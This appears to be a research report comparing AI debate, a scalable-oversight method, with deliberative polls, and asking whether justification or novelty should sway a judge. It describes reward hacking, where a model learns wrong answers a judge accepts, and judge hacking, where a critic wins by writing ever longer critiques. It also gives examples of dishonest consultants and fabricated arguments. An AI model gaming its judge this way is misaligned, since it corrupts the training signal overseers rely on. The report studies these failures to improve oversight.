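# Should justification, not novelty, move the judge in AI debate?

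## How AI debate and deliberative polls work

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems. Two systems, called debaters, argue over the answer to a question, and a judge decides which answer is correct. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and is usually less capable than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the first version in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of citizens, give them balanced briefings, have them discuss the issues in small groups and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin originated the method in 1988. There have since been more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*.

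### The problem debate is meant to solve

Developers train AI models partly on human ratings. People compare or score a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard that is. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and they can recognise success at some tasks they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. In the hardest tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the rater to notice. A second AI system could point out these flaws, but its objection may also be mistaken, so somebody has to check it. If the two systems keep answering each other until they reach a point the person can judge, the result is a debate.

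The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, on which a reader who does not understand the science cannot give useful feedback. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters cannot tell true from false, ordinary feedback trains a model to sound truthful. Debate is supposed to help because each side has an opponent with a reason to expose its errors. This works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues make this their central claim, and they regard whether it holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

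### One debate, turn by turn

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote pairs of statements about scientific developments that most laypeople know little about. One pair concerns the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in England. The true statement is that it achieved a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy. The false one is that it never generated plasma or sustained a fusion reaction. Before hearing any argument, the judge picks one of the two statements and rates confidence in that choice from 0 to 100.

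Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then take one side each. They write their opening arguments at the same time, in at most 100 words. In an invented example of such a debate, the debater with the true statement cites the 59 megajoules. The opponent argues in its opening that the machine never gave out more energy than it took in. This is true but irrelevant, because a machine can sustain fusion at a loss.

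Before the second round, each debater reads the other's opening. The first debater then explains why a net loss of energy does not settle the question. The second makes a new argument, claiming that the 59 megajoules came from the equipment that heats the gas. In the third and last round, the first debater answers that the figure is based on counts of neutrons, which fusion releases and the heating equipment does not. The judge reads the whole exchange, picks a statement again and gives a new confidence level.

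The judge knows only one side's explanation and whether the other side found a good reply to it. Nobody has shown the judge a neutron count, so the judge has to update (change how probable they think an answer is after hearing an argument) largely on trust.

Some experiments give the judge verified quotations as evidence. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of certified quotations from the story. The judge asked questions and stated a probability for each answer before deciding whether to continue the debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the stories from the judge but mostly used AI debaters. A tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the text, and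 the researchers told the judge to trust only those.

The scoring in Michael and colleagues' experiment specifies how the judge's and debaters' interests differ. The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice scored about −0.25 if they ended at 90% on the correct answer and about −3.42 if they ended at 10%. A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, so debaters gained by persuading the judge even when their answer was wrong.

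### The same question in a consultancy session

Researchers usually test whether the opponent makes a difference by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues unopposed for one answer. The judge can ask questions.

Suppose the consultant has to defend the false statement about the fusion machine. It opens with the net loss of energy. A judge who has heard something about a record can ask about it, and the consultant will say that the reports confused heating with fusion. The neutron counts never come up unless the judge knows to ask for them. The judge chooses after the fixed number of rounds. Carro and colleagues also ran a second session on each question, in which the consultant defended the true statement. A judge who believed every consultant would therefore be right half the time.

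Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both of the hidden-story experiments. Their accuracy was 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy in Michael and colleagues' study, where the debaters were people, and 88% and 78% in Khan and colleagues' study, where they were AI models. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

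Still, consultancy is a rather easy baseline to beat, because half the consultants have to argue for something false. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make this point about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also tested "open" consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it chooses, which is closer to how people use AI models. Their judges, which were weaker models, were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not.

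### Advice or training signal

A verdict has two uses, and much of the confusion about debate comes from mixing them up. A person with a decision to make can read a debate as advice, which is useful if it leaves them with a better answer than they had before. A developer can also use the verdict as a reward, a number that the AI system is trained to increase. Irving and colleagues mainly had this second use in mind. In their scheme the two agents' rewards sum to zero, and after training the system can give its answer without a debate, so the user might never see an argument.

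Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. One model played both parts. As "Alice" it solved a problem, and as "Bob" it criticised the solution. A debater like Bob, which only attacks the other's answer, is called a critic, though in some experiments, including one version of this one, the critic may also agree. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The judge did not learn during training. Neither the judge nor the players saw the correct answers, which the researchers kept for measuring the outcome.

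When the judge read Alice's solutions with no critic, Alice's reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because Alice was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With Bob as the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at about 75% instead of 73%. But in early runs without a word limit, Bob also exploited the judge. The judge favoured length, so Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. This is judge hacking, which means winning through a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

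The choice between the two uses therefore matters for how a judge should update. Bad advice spoils one decision, but if a judge hands out rewards, debaters learn to exploit its bad habits over many thousands of rounds. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some errors do more harm than others, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Many debate experiments, including Carro and colleagues', measure the accuracy of verdicts without training a model, so they are direct evidence about advice but only indirect evidence about training.

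### A deliberative poll from first survey to last

A deliberative poll, as described in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005), begins like an ordinary poll, with a random sample and a questionnaire. Those who agree to take part receive a briefing document with the main arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory board typically checks it for balance and accuracy. They then meet, usually for a weekend, and alternate between randomly assigned small groups and plenary sessions, where they put the groups' questions to a panel of experts and policymakers. Trained moderators keep talkative participants from dominating and make sure the group discusses every major argument. At the end, participants answer the original questions again. Many polls also survey a separate sample that does not deliberate, to see how much opinion would have changed without deliberation.

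The polls most relevant to this report took place online. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied three of them in *Beyond Polarization*, all on a Stanford platform with an automated moderator. Each room held about 5 to 12 people, who queued to speak for up to 45 seconds each and could vote to move to the next item. One event, *Shaping Our Future*, brought together 617 young adults in the United States in 2021 to discuss political, climate and economic reforms. It had no control group, and the sample was not nationally representative.

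The discussions at that event changed some opinions substantially. The share of participants who agreed that the minimum wage should reflect regional differences in the cost of living fell from 81.6% to 61.6%, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students put deliberative democracy into action* (2021). Participants had worried that businesses would relocate to places with lower wages. Others pointed out that the cost of living also differs within a single state.

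The organisers want to know what the public would think of a regional minimum wage if people had the time and information to consider it properly. They have no view on whether support for it ought to fall. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), an article on a later poll about climate and energy, says explicitly that the project did not aim to move participants in any particular direction. This neutrality has given the method a good reputation. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for the influence of AI models on their users' views, treats deliberative polling as a kind of influence that people often consider beneficial, unlike persuasion they regard as manipulative.

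### The two settings side by side

| | AI debate | Deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Two AI systems, and in some versions the judge | Citizens in small groups, then a panel of experts |
| What speakers gain by persuading | A higher score or reward | Nothing from the organisers |
| Is there a correct answer? | In most experiments, yes | Not to the policy questions |
| Who decides | A judge who defends neither answer | Nobody: each participant fills in a survey |
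| What researchers measure | Whether the verdict is right | How far opinions move |

AI debate and deliberative polls differ less in their proposed subject matter than the table suggests. Debate was never proposed only for questions with known answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists solving algebraic equations as a possible topic, but also choosing a restaurant and deciding which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. The last of these would suit a deliberative poll. Experimenters mostly stick to questions with known answers because, as Carro and colleagues explain, on a subjective question one can see that a debate has shifted the judge, but not that it has improved the judge's judgement. Polls have the same difficulty with participants' opinions, which have no answer key, though they often include a factual quiz, and scores on it tend to rise.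 In a 1999 Australian poll on becoming a republic, the share of participants who knew how the prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16% to 73%.

A more basic difference is what speakers stand to gain. Fishkin and Luskin think ordinary citizens may deliberate better than legislators because they have "no need to posture or negotiate". They can say what they believe and drop it when someone makes a better point. An AI debater with an assigned answer has to keep defending it, and if training rewards it for winning, it will look for whatever moves the judge. Michael and colleagues compare debate to a trial with a zealous advocate on each side, which seems a closer match than a deliberative poll.

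Goyal and colleagues found that groups in *Shaping Our Future* moved further towards the view expressed in discussion where speakers justified it better, and that novelty had no comparable effect. It is unclear whether justification should also move a judge more than novelty in an AI debate, because the citizens in these discussions had nothing to win and no correct answer to find.

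## What the deliberative polls found

Goyal and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether deliberation reshuffles opinions or moves everyone the same way, and justification was a side question. They used two polls that Stanford ran with Meta, one on the metaverse in 2022 with 6,342 participants and one on generative AI in 2023 with 1,529. Each poll had a control group that did not deliberate.

The researchers used Kendall's rank correlation (τ), which compares people two at a time. If Ann supported a proposal more strongly than Ben before the event, the pair keeps its order if she still does afterwards. The share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ)/2. On the median question in 2022, τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group, so about 62% of pairs kept their order after deliberating and about 65% without deliberating. The gap is small, but participants had the lower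 τ on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023.

These polls are good evidence that deliberation changes opinions. They cannot show which arguments changed people's minds, because the researchers had no clean way to match the transcripts to the survey questions. They could do so only for *Shaping Our Future*, which had no control group. All their findings about justification and novelty come from that event.

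### Scoring the discussions

*Shaping Our Future* ran with 38 American colleges and universities. Its 617 participants met in 116 groups across two sessions. In the first, on political reform, 60 groups discussed three proposals for changing how Americans elect their president. In the second, on climate and the economy, 56 groups discussed five proposals, including the regional minimum wage, a monthly grant of $1,000 to every adult and a tax on large fortunes. Each group's discussion of one proposal counts as one data point, for a total of 60 × 3 + 56 × 5 = 460.

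The researchers had language models score all 6,232 statements, which is 13 or 14 per data point. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated each statement from 1 to 5 for justification and for novelty. The justification rubric asked whether the statement "includes examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", which is only one of the things people mean by a well-justified claim. The novelty rubric asked whether it introduced new ideas, perspectives or solutions. A newer model, GPT-4o, scored each statement's stance as 0 for opposition to the proposal, 1 for neutrality and 2 for support. The researchers then averaged each score over all the statements in a discussion and fitted this regression:

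Δ*o* = β₀ + β₁*S* + β₂*N* + β₃*J* + β₄(*S* × *N*) + β₅(*S* × *J*) + β₆*O* + β₇*L* + proposal effects + error

Here Δ*o* is the room's average change of opinion on the survey's 0-to-10 scale, *S* is average support, *N* is average novelty and *J* is average justification. *O* is the room's average opinion before the event, and *L* is the logarithm of the number of statements. The proposal effects give each of the eight proposals its own baseline.

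The coefficient β₁ measures how much further opinion moved towards a proposal in rooms that voiced more support for it. The coefficients on the two products measure whether this link was stronger where the talk was better justified (β₅) or more novel (β₄). Justification alone has no obvious direction of effect, since people can give examples for or against a proposal.

| | All participants | Listeners only |
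|---|---|---|
| Support | 1.603 (0.131) | 1.190 (0.243) |
| Justification | −0.034 (0.093) | 0.401 (0.169) |
| Novelty | 0.032 (0.146) | 0.048 (0.363) |
| Support × justification | 0.470 (0.203) | 0.913 (0.394) |
| Support × novelty | −0.118 (0.292) | −0.071 (0.932) |

The brackets contain standard errors. Listeners are participants who said nothing about the proposal in question, on average 28.4% of a room.

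Suppose two rooms discuss the wealth tax, and the statements are neutral on average (1.0) in the first but lean towards the tax (1.5) in the second. If justification is average in both rooms, the slope is 1.603, so the regression predicts that opinion in the second room will move 0.80 points further towards the tax. If justification is one point above average in both, the slope is 1.603 + 0.470 = 2.073, and the predicted gap is 1.04 points. If it is one point below average, the slope is 1.133 and the gap is 0.57 points. A full point of justification is probably a large difference between rooms, because averaging over a dozen or more statements evens out the scores.

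The amount of support voiced in a room predicts the change in opinion rather well, and the link is closer in better-justified discussions (*p* = 0.021; 95% confidence interval for the coefficient about 0.07 to 0.87). But most of the link does not depend on justification. When justification is one point below average, the slope is still about 70% of its size at average justification.

The product's coefficient for novelty is slightly negative and far from significant (*p* = 0.685). This result is the only basis for the claim that novelty had no comparable effect.

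Someone who changed their mind while reading the briefing might then speak for the proposal, in which case the speech would be a result of the opinion change, not its cause. This cannot explain a shift among listeners, who never spoke. Among them the slope is 1.190 at average justification, 2.103 one point above average and 0.277 one point below. Justification thus seems to have mattered more to listeners than to the room as a whole, and at average levels of support listeners also moved towards proposals whose discussion contained more justification. However, a typical room had only about three listeners per proposal. The standard errors are roughly two to three times as large as for all participants, and the regression explains 21% of the variation, compared with 53% for all participants.

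### How firm is the contrast with novelty?

The claim "justification, not novelty" requires a significant difference between the two coefficients, which does not follow from the fact that only one of them is significantly different from zero.

The difference between the two products is 0.470 − (−0.118) = 0.588. If the two estimates are independent, its standard error is √(0.203² + 0.292²), or about 0.36, which puts the difference 1.65 standard errors from zero, with a *p*-value of about 0.10 and a 95% interval from −0.11 to 1.29. Justification therefore probably mattered more than novelty, but the two may have mattered equally. Among listeners the difference is 0.98 with a standard error of about 1.01, which is too imprecise to help much in comparing the two.

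The assumption of independence may be wrong, since both estimates come from the same regression. A correlation of +0.5 between them would reduce the standard error to about 0.26 and make the difference significant, while a correlation of −0.5 would raise it to about 0.43. A negative correlation seems more likely, because a statement with a fresh example will often score well on both scales, and when two predictors rise together, a higher estimate for one coefficient usually comes with a lower estimate for the other. Goyal and colleagues could test directly whether the two coefficients are equal, which takes one line of code once the model is fitted.

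Averaging each room's scores also makes an effect of novelty hard to detect. If 12 statements in a discussion score 2 for novelty and one scores 5, the average is 2.23, close to the 2.0 of a room where nobody had a new idea. Yet that one idea might matter a great deal. Someone discussing a regional minimum wage might point out that the cost of living also varies within a state. The point could change the whole room's mind, and everyone who repeated it would lower the room's novelty score. Giving examples is more of a habit, which a whole room can share. Novelty's own coefficient has a standard error of 0.146, compared with 0.093 for justification, as one would expect if rooms differed less in average novelty.

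The analysis leaves out another group who might have responded to new information, the people who had no opinion before the event. "No opinion" made up 14.0% of answers before the event and 3.2% afterwards. The researchers excluded these people because they cannot calculate a change for someone who started without a position. They list this among their limitations, since people who form an opinion during the event may differ from those who already had one.

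The 460 data points are not all independent, because they come from only 116 rooms, and each room supplies three or five of them from the same people. A very persuasive speaker would affect every data point from their room. The researchers used HC3 standard errors, which allow the scatter to differ between data points but don't account for this dependence. Clustering the errors by room would account for it. The published table doesn't give enough information to tell how much difference this would make, but the justification result would no longer pass the usual 5% threshold if its standard error were 18% larger (0.240 instead of 0.203). The researchers also decided against giving each room its own baseline, because with so few data points per room they would have lost statistical power. They acknowledge that differences in personality or group dynamics could therefore bias the results.

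They also warn that failing to find an effect of novelty doesn't show that there is none, and that they may need to revise their measure. Yet they conclude by advising facilitators to encourage reason-giving rather than prioritise new information. Their evidence supports encouraging reasons but, given their own warning, doesn't give facilitators good grounds for caring less about new information.

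### Which arguments did people take up?

In their abstract, Goyal and colleagues interpret the result as "selective uptake of well-reasoned arguments". This implies that participants heard good and bad arguments, and that their opinions moved towards the positions the good ones supported. The regression cannot show this, because *J* is an average over everyone who spoke, whichever side they took.

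Two more hypothetical rooms discuss the wealth tax, each with eight statements for it and four against. In the first room, the supporters give good examples and score 4 for justification, while the opponents merely assert their view and score 1. In the second, the supporters score 2.5 and the opponents 4. Both rooms average 1.33 for support and 3 for justification, so the regression predicts the same change of opinion in each. But if people adopt the better-justified arguments, the first room should move further towards the tax than the second.

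The researchers have a stance and a justification score for every statement, so they could easily average justification separately for supporters and opponents and check whether opinion moved towards the side with the better score. Without that analysis, several other explanations remain possible. Perhaps some rooms had more engaged participants, who gave more examples and also listened more closely to everything, including bare assertions. The platform assigned participants to rooms at random, but nobody assigned some rooms to hear better-justified arguments.

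Another possibility is that justification made the statements easier to score. A speaker who gives an example usually makes their side clear. If GPT-4o scored the stance of these statements more accurately, average support would contain less error in rooms with a lot of justification. Random error in a predictor flattens its slope, so the slope would be steeper in those rooms even if justification persuaded nobody.

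The stance scores contain error. Four graduate students labelled 40 statements, and all four agreed on only 15 of them. The researchers then compared GPT-4o with each student to see which was closer to the average of the other three. GPT-4o was closer in 36 of the 160 comparisons, the student was closer in 10, and 114 were ties. The model is therefore about as reliable as a person on a task where people often disagree. The researchers ran no such check on this event's justification and novelty scores, relying instead on a rubric from earlier work, which had found that language models could match human raters.

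A control group would have shown how much opinions change without deliberation (a good deal, judging by the Meta polls), but not which arguments persuaded people. To find that out, researchers would have to control what participants hear, for example by giving some rooms a claim with an example and other rooms the same claim without one. Goyal and colleagues say that their design does not support causal conclusions.

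### Reasons from one person to another

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, looked more closely at individual participants in an earlier deliberative poll, held in the United States in January 2004, before that year's presidential primaries. Participants met online for five one-hour discussions of issues such as the Iraq war and free trade. They could hear but not see each other. After dropping one group whose transcripts were missing, Westwood had 264 people in 15 groups.

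The participants made 2,332 on-topic statements. Westwood separated the 821 that addressed a particular person from the 1,511 that addressed the whole group, and human coders rated the justification in each on a four-step scale from none to sophisticated. About 89% of the statements to an individual contained some justification, compared with about 69% of those to the group.

Westwood then counted how many justified statements each participant heard from peers more liberal than themselves and how many from peers more conservative. On all four issues he tested, each statement from a more liberal peer was associated with a liberal shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Each statement from a more conservative peer was associated with a smaller conservative shift of 0.02 to 0.10 points, which was significant on three of the four issues.

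This evidence is finer-grained than a room average because it connects the person who heard an argument with the side it came from. But Westwood counted only justified statements, so he could not show that they moved people further than unjustified ones would have. Perhaps being addressed by name by another participant was enough to move them. He also found no significant differences between the levels of justification, though he notes that some levels had too few statements to detect any. He assumed that liberals argued for liberal positions and conservatives for conservative ones, and a spot check of 100 statements supported this.

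Westwood also found, similarly to the finding about novelty, that participants who learned more, as measured by a quiz on political facts and the candidates' positions, did not change their opinions more. He suggests this may be because the issues were prominent national ones on which many people had firm views. A factual quiz is also at best an indirect measure of whether someone heard a new argument.

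### Conflicting results from Europe

The European evidence comes largely from EuroPolis, a three-day deliberative poll on immigration and climate change that brought together citizens from across the European Union in 2009. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2014), in *Deliberative and non-deliberative persuasion*, asked whether statements backed by reasons affected participants' opinions on immigration. Gerber (2013) explains the design in *Examining the 'Gold Standard'*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the paper as a chapter. The researchers coded the discussions of 13 of the 25 groups, recording which positions came with a reason properly linked to the conclusion and which position people repeated most often.

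The second measure is there because repetition can also persuade people. Psychologists have found that hearing a statement several times makes people more inclined to believe it. In *Shaping Our Future*, a room where supporters kept repeating themselves would score high on average support, so some of the strong link between support and opinion change might come from repetition or from pressure to agree with the majority. The EuroPolis design, by contrast, is meant to separate these influences from the effect of reasons. Gerber also points out that when both sides have good arguments, participants may move towards the middle or stay where they are. A discussion with excellent justification can therefore produce very little opinion change.

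Goyal and colleagues cite the 2014 paper as finding that statements backed by reasons changed opinions more. Other researchers interpret its results as varying by topic and count it among the mixed evidence.

A study of all 25 EuroPolis groups found no significant link between discussion quality and opinion change. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, compared 348 participants with a control group of 729. The event changed opinions. For example, participants' average support for immigration rose from 5.47 to 5.79 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the control group stayed at about 5.1. Sanders tried to explain the change by what participants had learned, how good the discussions were, pressure to conform, and how useful participants found the experts, politicians, briefing documents and informal conversations. Only 4 of the 72 coefficients he estimated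 were significant, roughly what one would expect by chance, and none of those 4 was for discussion quality.

But this conflicts less with the American finding than it seems to, because Sanders tested only whether better discussions moved people in one particular direction, such as towards more liberal views on immigration. The similar test in Goyal and colleagues' regression is the coefficient for justification on its own, which for all participants is −0.034, effectively zero. They found an effect only when they combined justification with the direction of the arguments, which Sanders did not do. He also measured quality rather crudely, by averaging participants' own ratings of their group, because funding had allowed coding of the actual discussions in only seven groups.

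An experiment in Geneva gives stronger reason to doubt that opinion change is a sign of good arguments. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, had groups discuss whether foreigners should have more political rights. Some participants had to state a position at the start, some did not, and some were asked to reflect first. Opinions changed most among those who did not have to state a position, but in those groups deliberation was poor, people learned nothing measurable, and group influence was strongest.

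### Personal stories and random seating

Goyal and colleagues' rubric gives credit for anecdotes, so evidence on personal stories is relevant too. In 2019, 65 residents of Shizuoka Prefecture in Japan met in eight small groups to discuss who should have a say in restarting a local nuclear power plant. Researchers coded the residents' 4,187 statements. About a quarter contained a reason, and only 99 contained a personal experience, such as a visit to the plant or a power cut after the 2011 earthquake.

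Groups that told more personal stories changed their opinions more about whether to trust the usual decision-makers, but less about the national interest in the matter. On a third set of questions, stories made no detectable difference. Reasons had no clear effect on any of the three. Goyal and colleagues cite this event as showing that personal experiences have a significant impact on opinion change, but they do not mention that the effects went in opposite directions. Both the positive and the negative results are weak evidence, because there were only eight groups and the scores for stories and reasons varied only between groups.

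In June 2010 the organisation AmericaSpeaks brought together nearly 3,000 people in 19 cities to discuss the federal budget. The event used methods similar to those of a deliberative poll, though it was not one, and it provides the best evidence about cause and effect. Within each city, the organisers assigned people to tables at random, usually about ten to a table. Participants did not choose their company, so if those seated among conservatives then became more conservative than similar people at other tables, the table must have caused the difference.

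The more conservative or liberal the other people at a table were beforehand, the further participants moved in that direction. The effect was similar for liberals, moderates and conservatives, and like-minded tables did not drive people to extremes. People at the same table also shifted together on particular proposals, such as a federal sales tax, in ways that their general political outlook did not explain. The researchers found the same pattern in data from a 2007 event on health care in California.

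However, the organisers randomised who sat together but not what they said to each other, and the researchers did not code the arguments. They found that participants who called the discussion informative shifted more on particular proposals, often away from their own side's usual position. These participants may have shifted because they heard good reasons or because they heard something new. Or perhaps changing their minds made them more inclined to call the discussion informative.

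### Where the studies agree

*Shaping Our Future*, the 2004 poll and the AmericaSpeaks event all suggest that people in discussions tend to move towards the views of those they talk to. Because seating was random, this is hard to explain by people choosing like-minded company. The effect is also by far the strongest result in *Shaping Our Future*, where it held even for discussions with little justification.

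The studies agree less about whether giving reasons matters. Goyal and colleagues found that justification strengthened the effect. Westwood's results are compatible with this, although he had no unjustified statements for comparison. The EuroPolis results are mixed, and those from the Japanese groups provide no support. On balance, giving reasons seems likely to help persuade people in a deliberative poll, but it is uncertain how much it helps and on which topics.

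Only Goyal and colleagues measured the novelty of what participants said. The claim that novelty matters less than justification therefore rests on a difference of 0.588 between two coefficients from one event, with no direct test of whether that difference is real.

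## What "well justified" can mean

"Well justified" has at least three senses that are easy to confuse. Stated support means the speaker offers some reason, example or source, however weak. Sufficient support means the reason, if true, would make the claim substantially more likely. Checked support means the judge has confirmed that the reason is true and bears on the claim.

In the invented debate about the fusion machine, the debater defending the false statement gave two reasons. The first, that the machine lost energy overall, is true but irrelevant. The second, that the 59 megajoules came from the heating equipment, would be strong support if it were true. A judge who only requires debaters to give reasons would credit both. A judge who requires reasons that would be sufficient if true would dismiss the first but accept the second. Only a judge who also checked whether the reasons were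 true would reject both.

Whether a debate judge should learn anything from the poll result therefore depends on which of these senses the researchers measured.

### The poll rubric

The rubric that GPT-4 applied to *Shaping Our Future* comes from *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues, 2024). Gelauff and colleagues wanted a cheap way to monitor discussions on the Stanford platform. They adapted the rubric from checklists for assessing students' contributions to online courses, one of which covers whether participants draw on their own experience. For each statement, GPT-4 received the proposal, everything people had already said about it, and the statement itself. It then rated whether the statement gave supporting examples or anecdotes, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

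This is a narrow form of stated support. A speaker can earn a 5 with a story that is atypical or untrue. Under a literal reading of the rubric, a speaker who argues rigorously from general principles but gives no example should get a 1, though GPT-4 may not have been that strict. Goyal and colleagues describe their result as about "well-reasoned arguments", but the rubric doesn't cover the quality of the reasoning.

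The rubric makes more sense for a deliberative poll than it might seem to, because many of the proposals raise questions about how a policy would affect people's lives. Someone who has lived on the minimum wage in an expensive city knows something about this that other participants may not. Their story is evidence, even if it is only one case. A personal story is much weaker evidence on a question such as whether a machine sustained a fusion reaction.

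### The Discourse Quality Index

Political scientists have an older and more demanding scale. In *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003), Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues developed the Discourse Quality Index for parliamentary debates. They based it on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of how people should argue about what to do. Westwood coded the 2004 poll using one of the index's seven components, the level of justification. The examples below come from a 1998 debate on women's issues in the British House of Commons. The last column gives the share of Westwood's 2,332 statements at each level.

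| Level | What the speaker gives | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | A demand without a reason | The government should keep supporting a Welsh scheme for women | 24% |
| 1, inferior | A reason with no link to the demand, or only illustrations | Parents should need receipts for the childcare allowance, or they could spend it on washing machines | 23% |
| 2, qualified | One reason with a link to the demand | Taxing men and women separately would give abused women the courage to leave | 49% |
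| 3, sophisticated | At least two complete justifications | Family-friendly employment policies should cover fathers, for three separate reasons | 4% |

A speaker does not have to spell out the link, as long as the coder has no reasonable doubt that everyone in the debate understands it. The washing-machine example shows how much this rule leaves to the coder's judgment. The missing step (public money should go on childcare) is easy to fill in, but Steenbergen and colleagues gave the example only a 1 because the speaker offered no argument or evidence that parents would misspend the money.

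The rule about illustrations conflicts with the poll rubric. A demand backed only by a vivid story gets a 1 out of 3 on the index but could get a 5 out of 5 from GPT-4. Westwood and Goyal et al. both write about "justification", but a speaker could score well on one scale and badly on the other.

In practice the two studies are closer than their scales are, because Westwood merged levels 1 to 3 when he analyzed opinion change and counted a statement as justified if it contained any reason. His result is therefore also about stated support, though of any kind, not just examples.

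Level 2 comes closer to sufficient support because the speaker has to connect the reason to the conclusion. But coders only check whether there is a connection, not how strong it is. Level 3 counts complete arguments, so two weak ones outrank a single decisive one. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that Habermas's approach pays too little attention to the substance of arguments, and they admit that their index shares this weakness.

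They also left out Habermas's requirement that speakers be sincere, because coders cannot observe sincerity. This omission matters far more in an AI debate than in a poll, because one of the debaters has to defend a false answer.

### Relevant, acceptable and sufficient reasons

Philosophers who study everyday arguments have a more exacting test, which Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair popularized in the 1970s. An argument passes the test, and is cogent, if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to support it. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi et al., 2017) builds this test into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions of argument quality and uses the taxonomy to annotate 320 arguments. The taxonomy separates cogency from effectiveness, which is success in persuading the audience, and from reasonableness, which is how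 far the argument helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept.

Sufficient support corresponds to two parts of cogency, relevance and sufficiency. This is especially clear in the simplified definitions from *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), where raters judge whether the reasons are relevant and sufficient "assuming they are true".

Acceptability is a weaker standard than checked support. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes a premise as acceptable if it is "rationally worthy of being believed to be true". Whether a premise meets that standard depends on what the reader knows. If a debater invents a plausible source and the judge cannot look it up, the judge may be rational to believe it.

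Defining "well justified" as "effective", meaning persuasive, doesn't help here. It would then be trivial that well-justified statements persuade people, and a judge who rewarded effectiveness would reward any argument that happened to persuade them. Reasonableness is more promising because it depends partly on whether an argument answers the objections one would expect, and an opponent in a debate supplies such objections. But an argument can answer every objection with a falsehood, so reasonableness doesn't guarantee truth either.

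### Four statements about snakes

A simple factual question shows how far these measures can diverge. Do all snakes lay eggs? The answer is no, but suppose the judge doesn't know this and hears four statements:

- An anecdote: "Yes. My uncle bred corn snakes. Every summer he found a clutch of eggs in the moss, and I once watched the young cut their way out."
- An invented citation: "Yes. A 2014 survey in the *Annals of Snake Reproduction* covered every known species and recorded no live births."
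- A counterexample: "No. Adders give birth to live young."
- A deduction: "Yes. All reptiles lay eggs, and snakes are reptiles."

All four contain stated support. The scores below follow the literal wording of each measure, and another rater might well differ by a point. The Discourse Quality Index is meant for proposals about what to do, so it doesn't quite fit a factual claim. Effectiveness and reasonableness are missing because they depend on the audience. The last column assumes that the judge can consult a reliable book on snakes.

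| | Poll rubric (1–5) | Discourse Quality Index (0–3) | Cogency (1–3) | Sufficient support | Checked support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | 5 | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Invented citation | 2 | 2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Counterexample | 4 | 1 or 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Deduction | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |

The anecdote scores highest on the poll rubric, but it is the only statement that fails the test of sufficient support. The uncle's eggs are real, and the book would confirm that corn snakes lay eggs, but one egg-laying species is very weak evidence about thousands of others. The deduction scores lowest on the poll rubric, but it scores higher than the anecdote on the Discourse Quality Index because its inference is complete.

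A coder using the index might treat the counterexample as a mere illustration and give it a 1, or decide that everyone understands the missing step (adders are snakes) and give it a 2. Neither score reflects that a single live-bearing species refutes the claim about all snakes.

The deduction shows why sufficient support isn't enough. If all reptiles lay eggs, then all snakes do, so the premise cannot be more probable than the conclusion. A judge who is 60% confident that all snakes lay eggs should be at most 60% confident that all reptiles do. The inference is valid, but it gets only a 2 for cogency because it gives the judge no reason to become more confident in the conclusion unless they have independent grounds for believing the premise.

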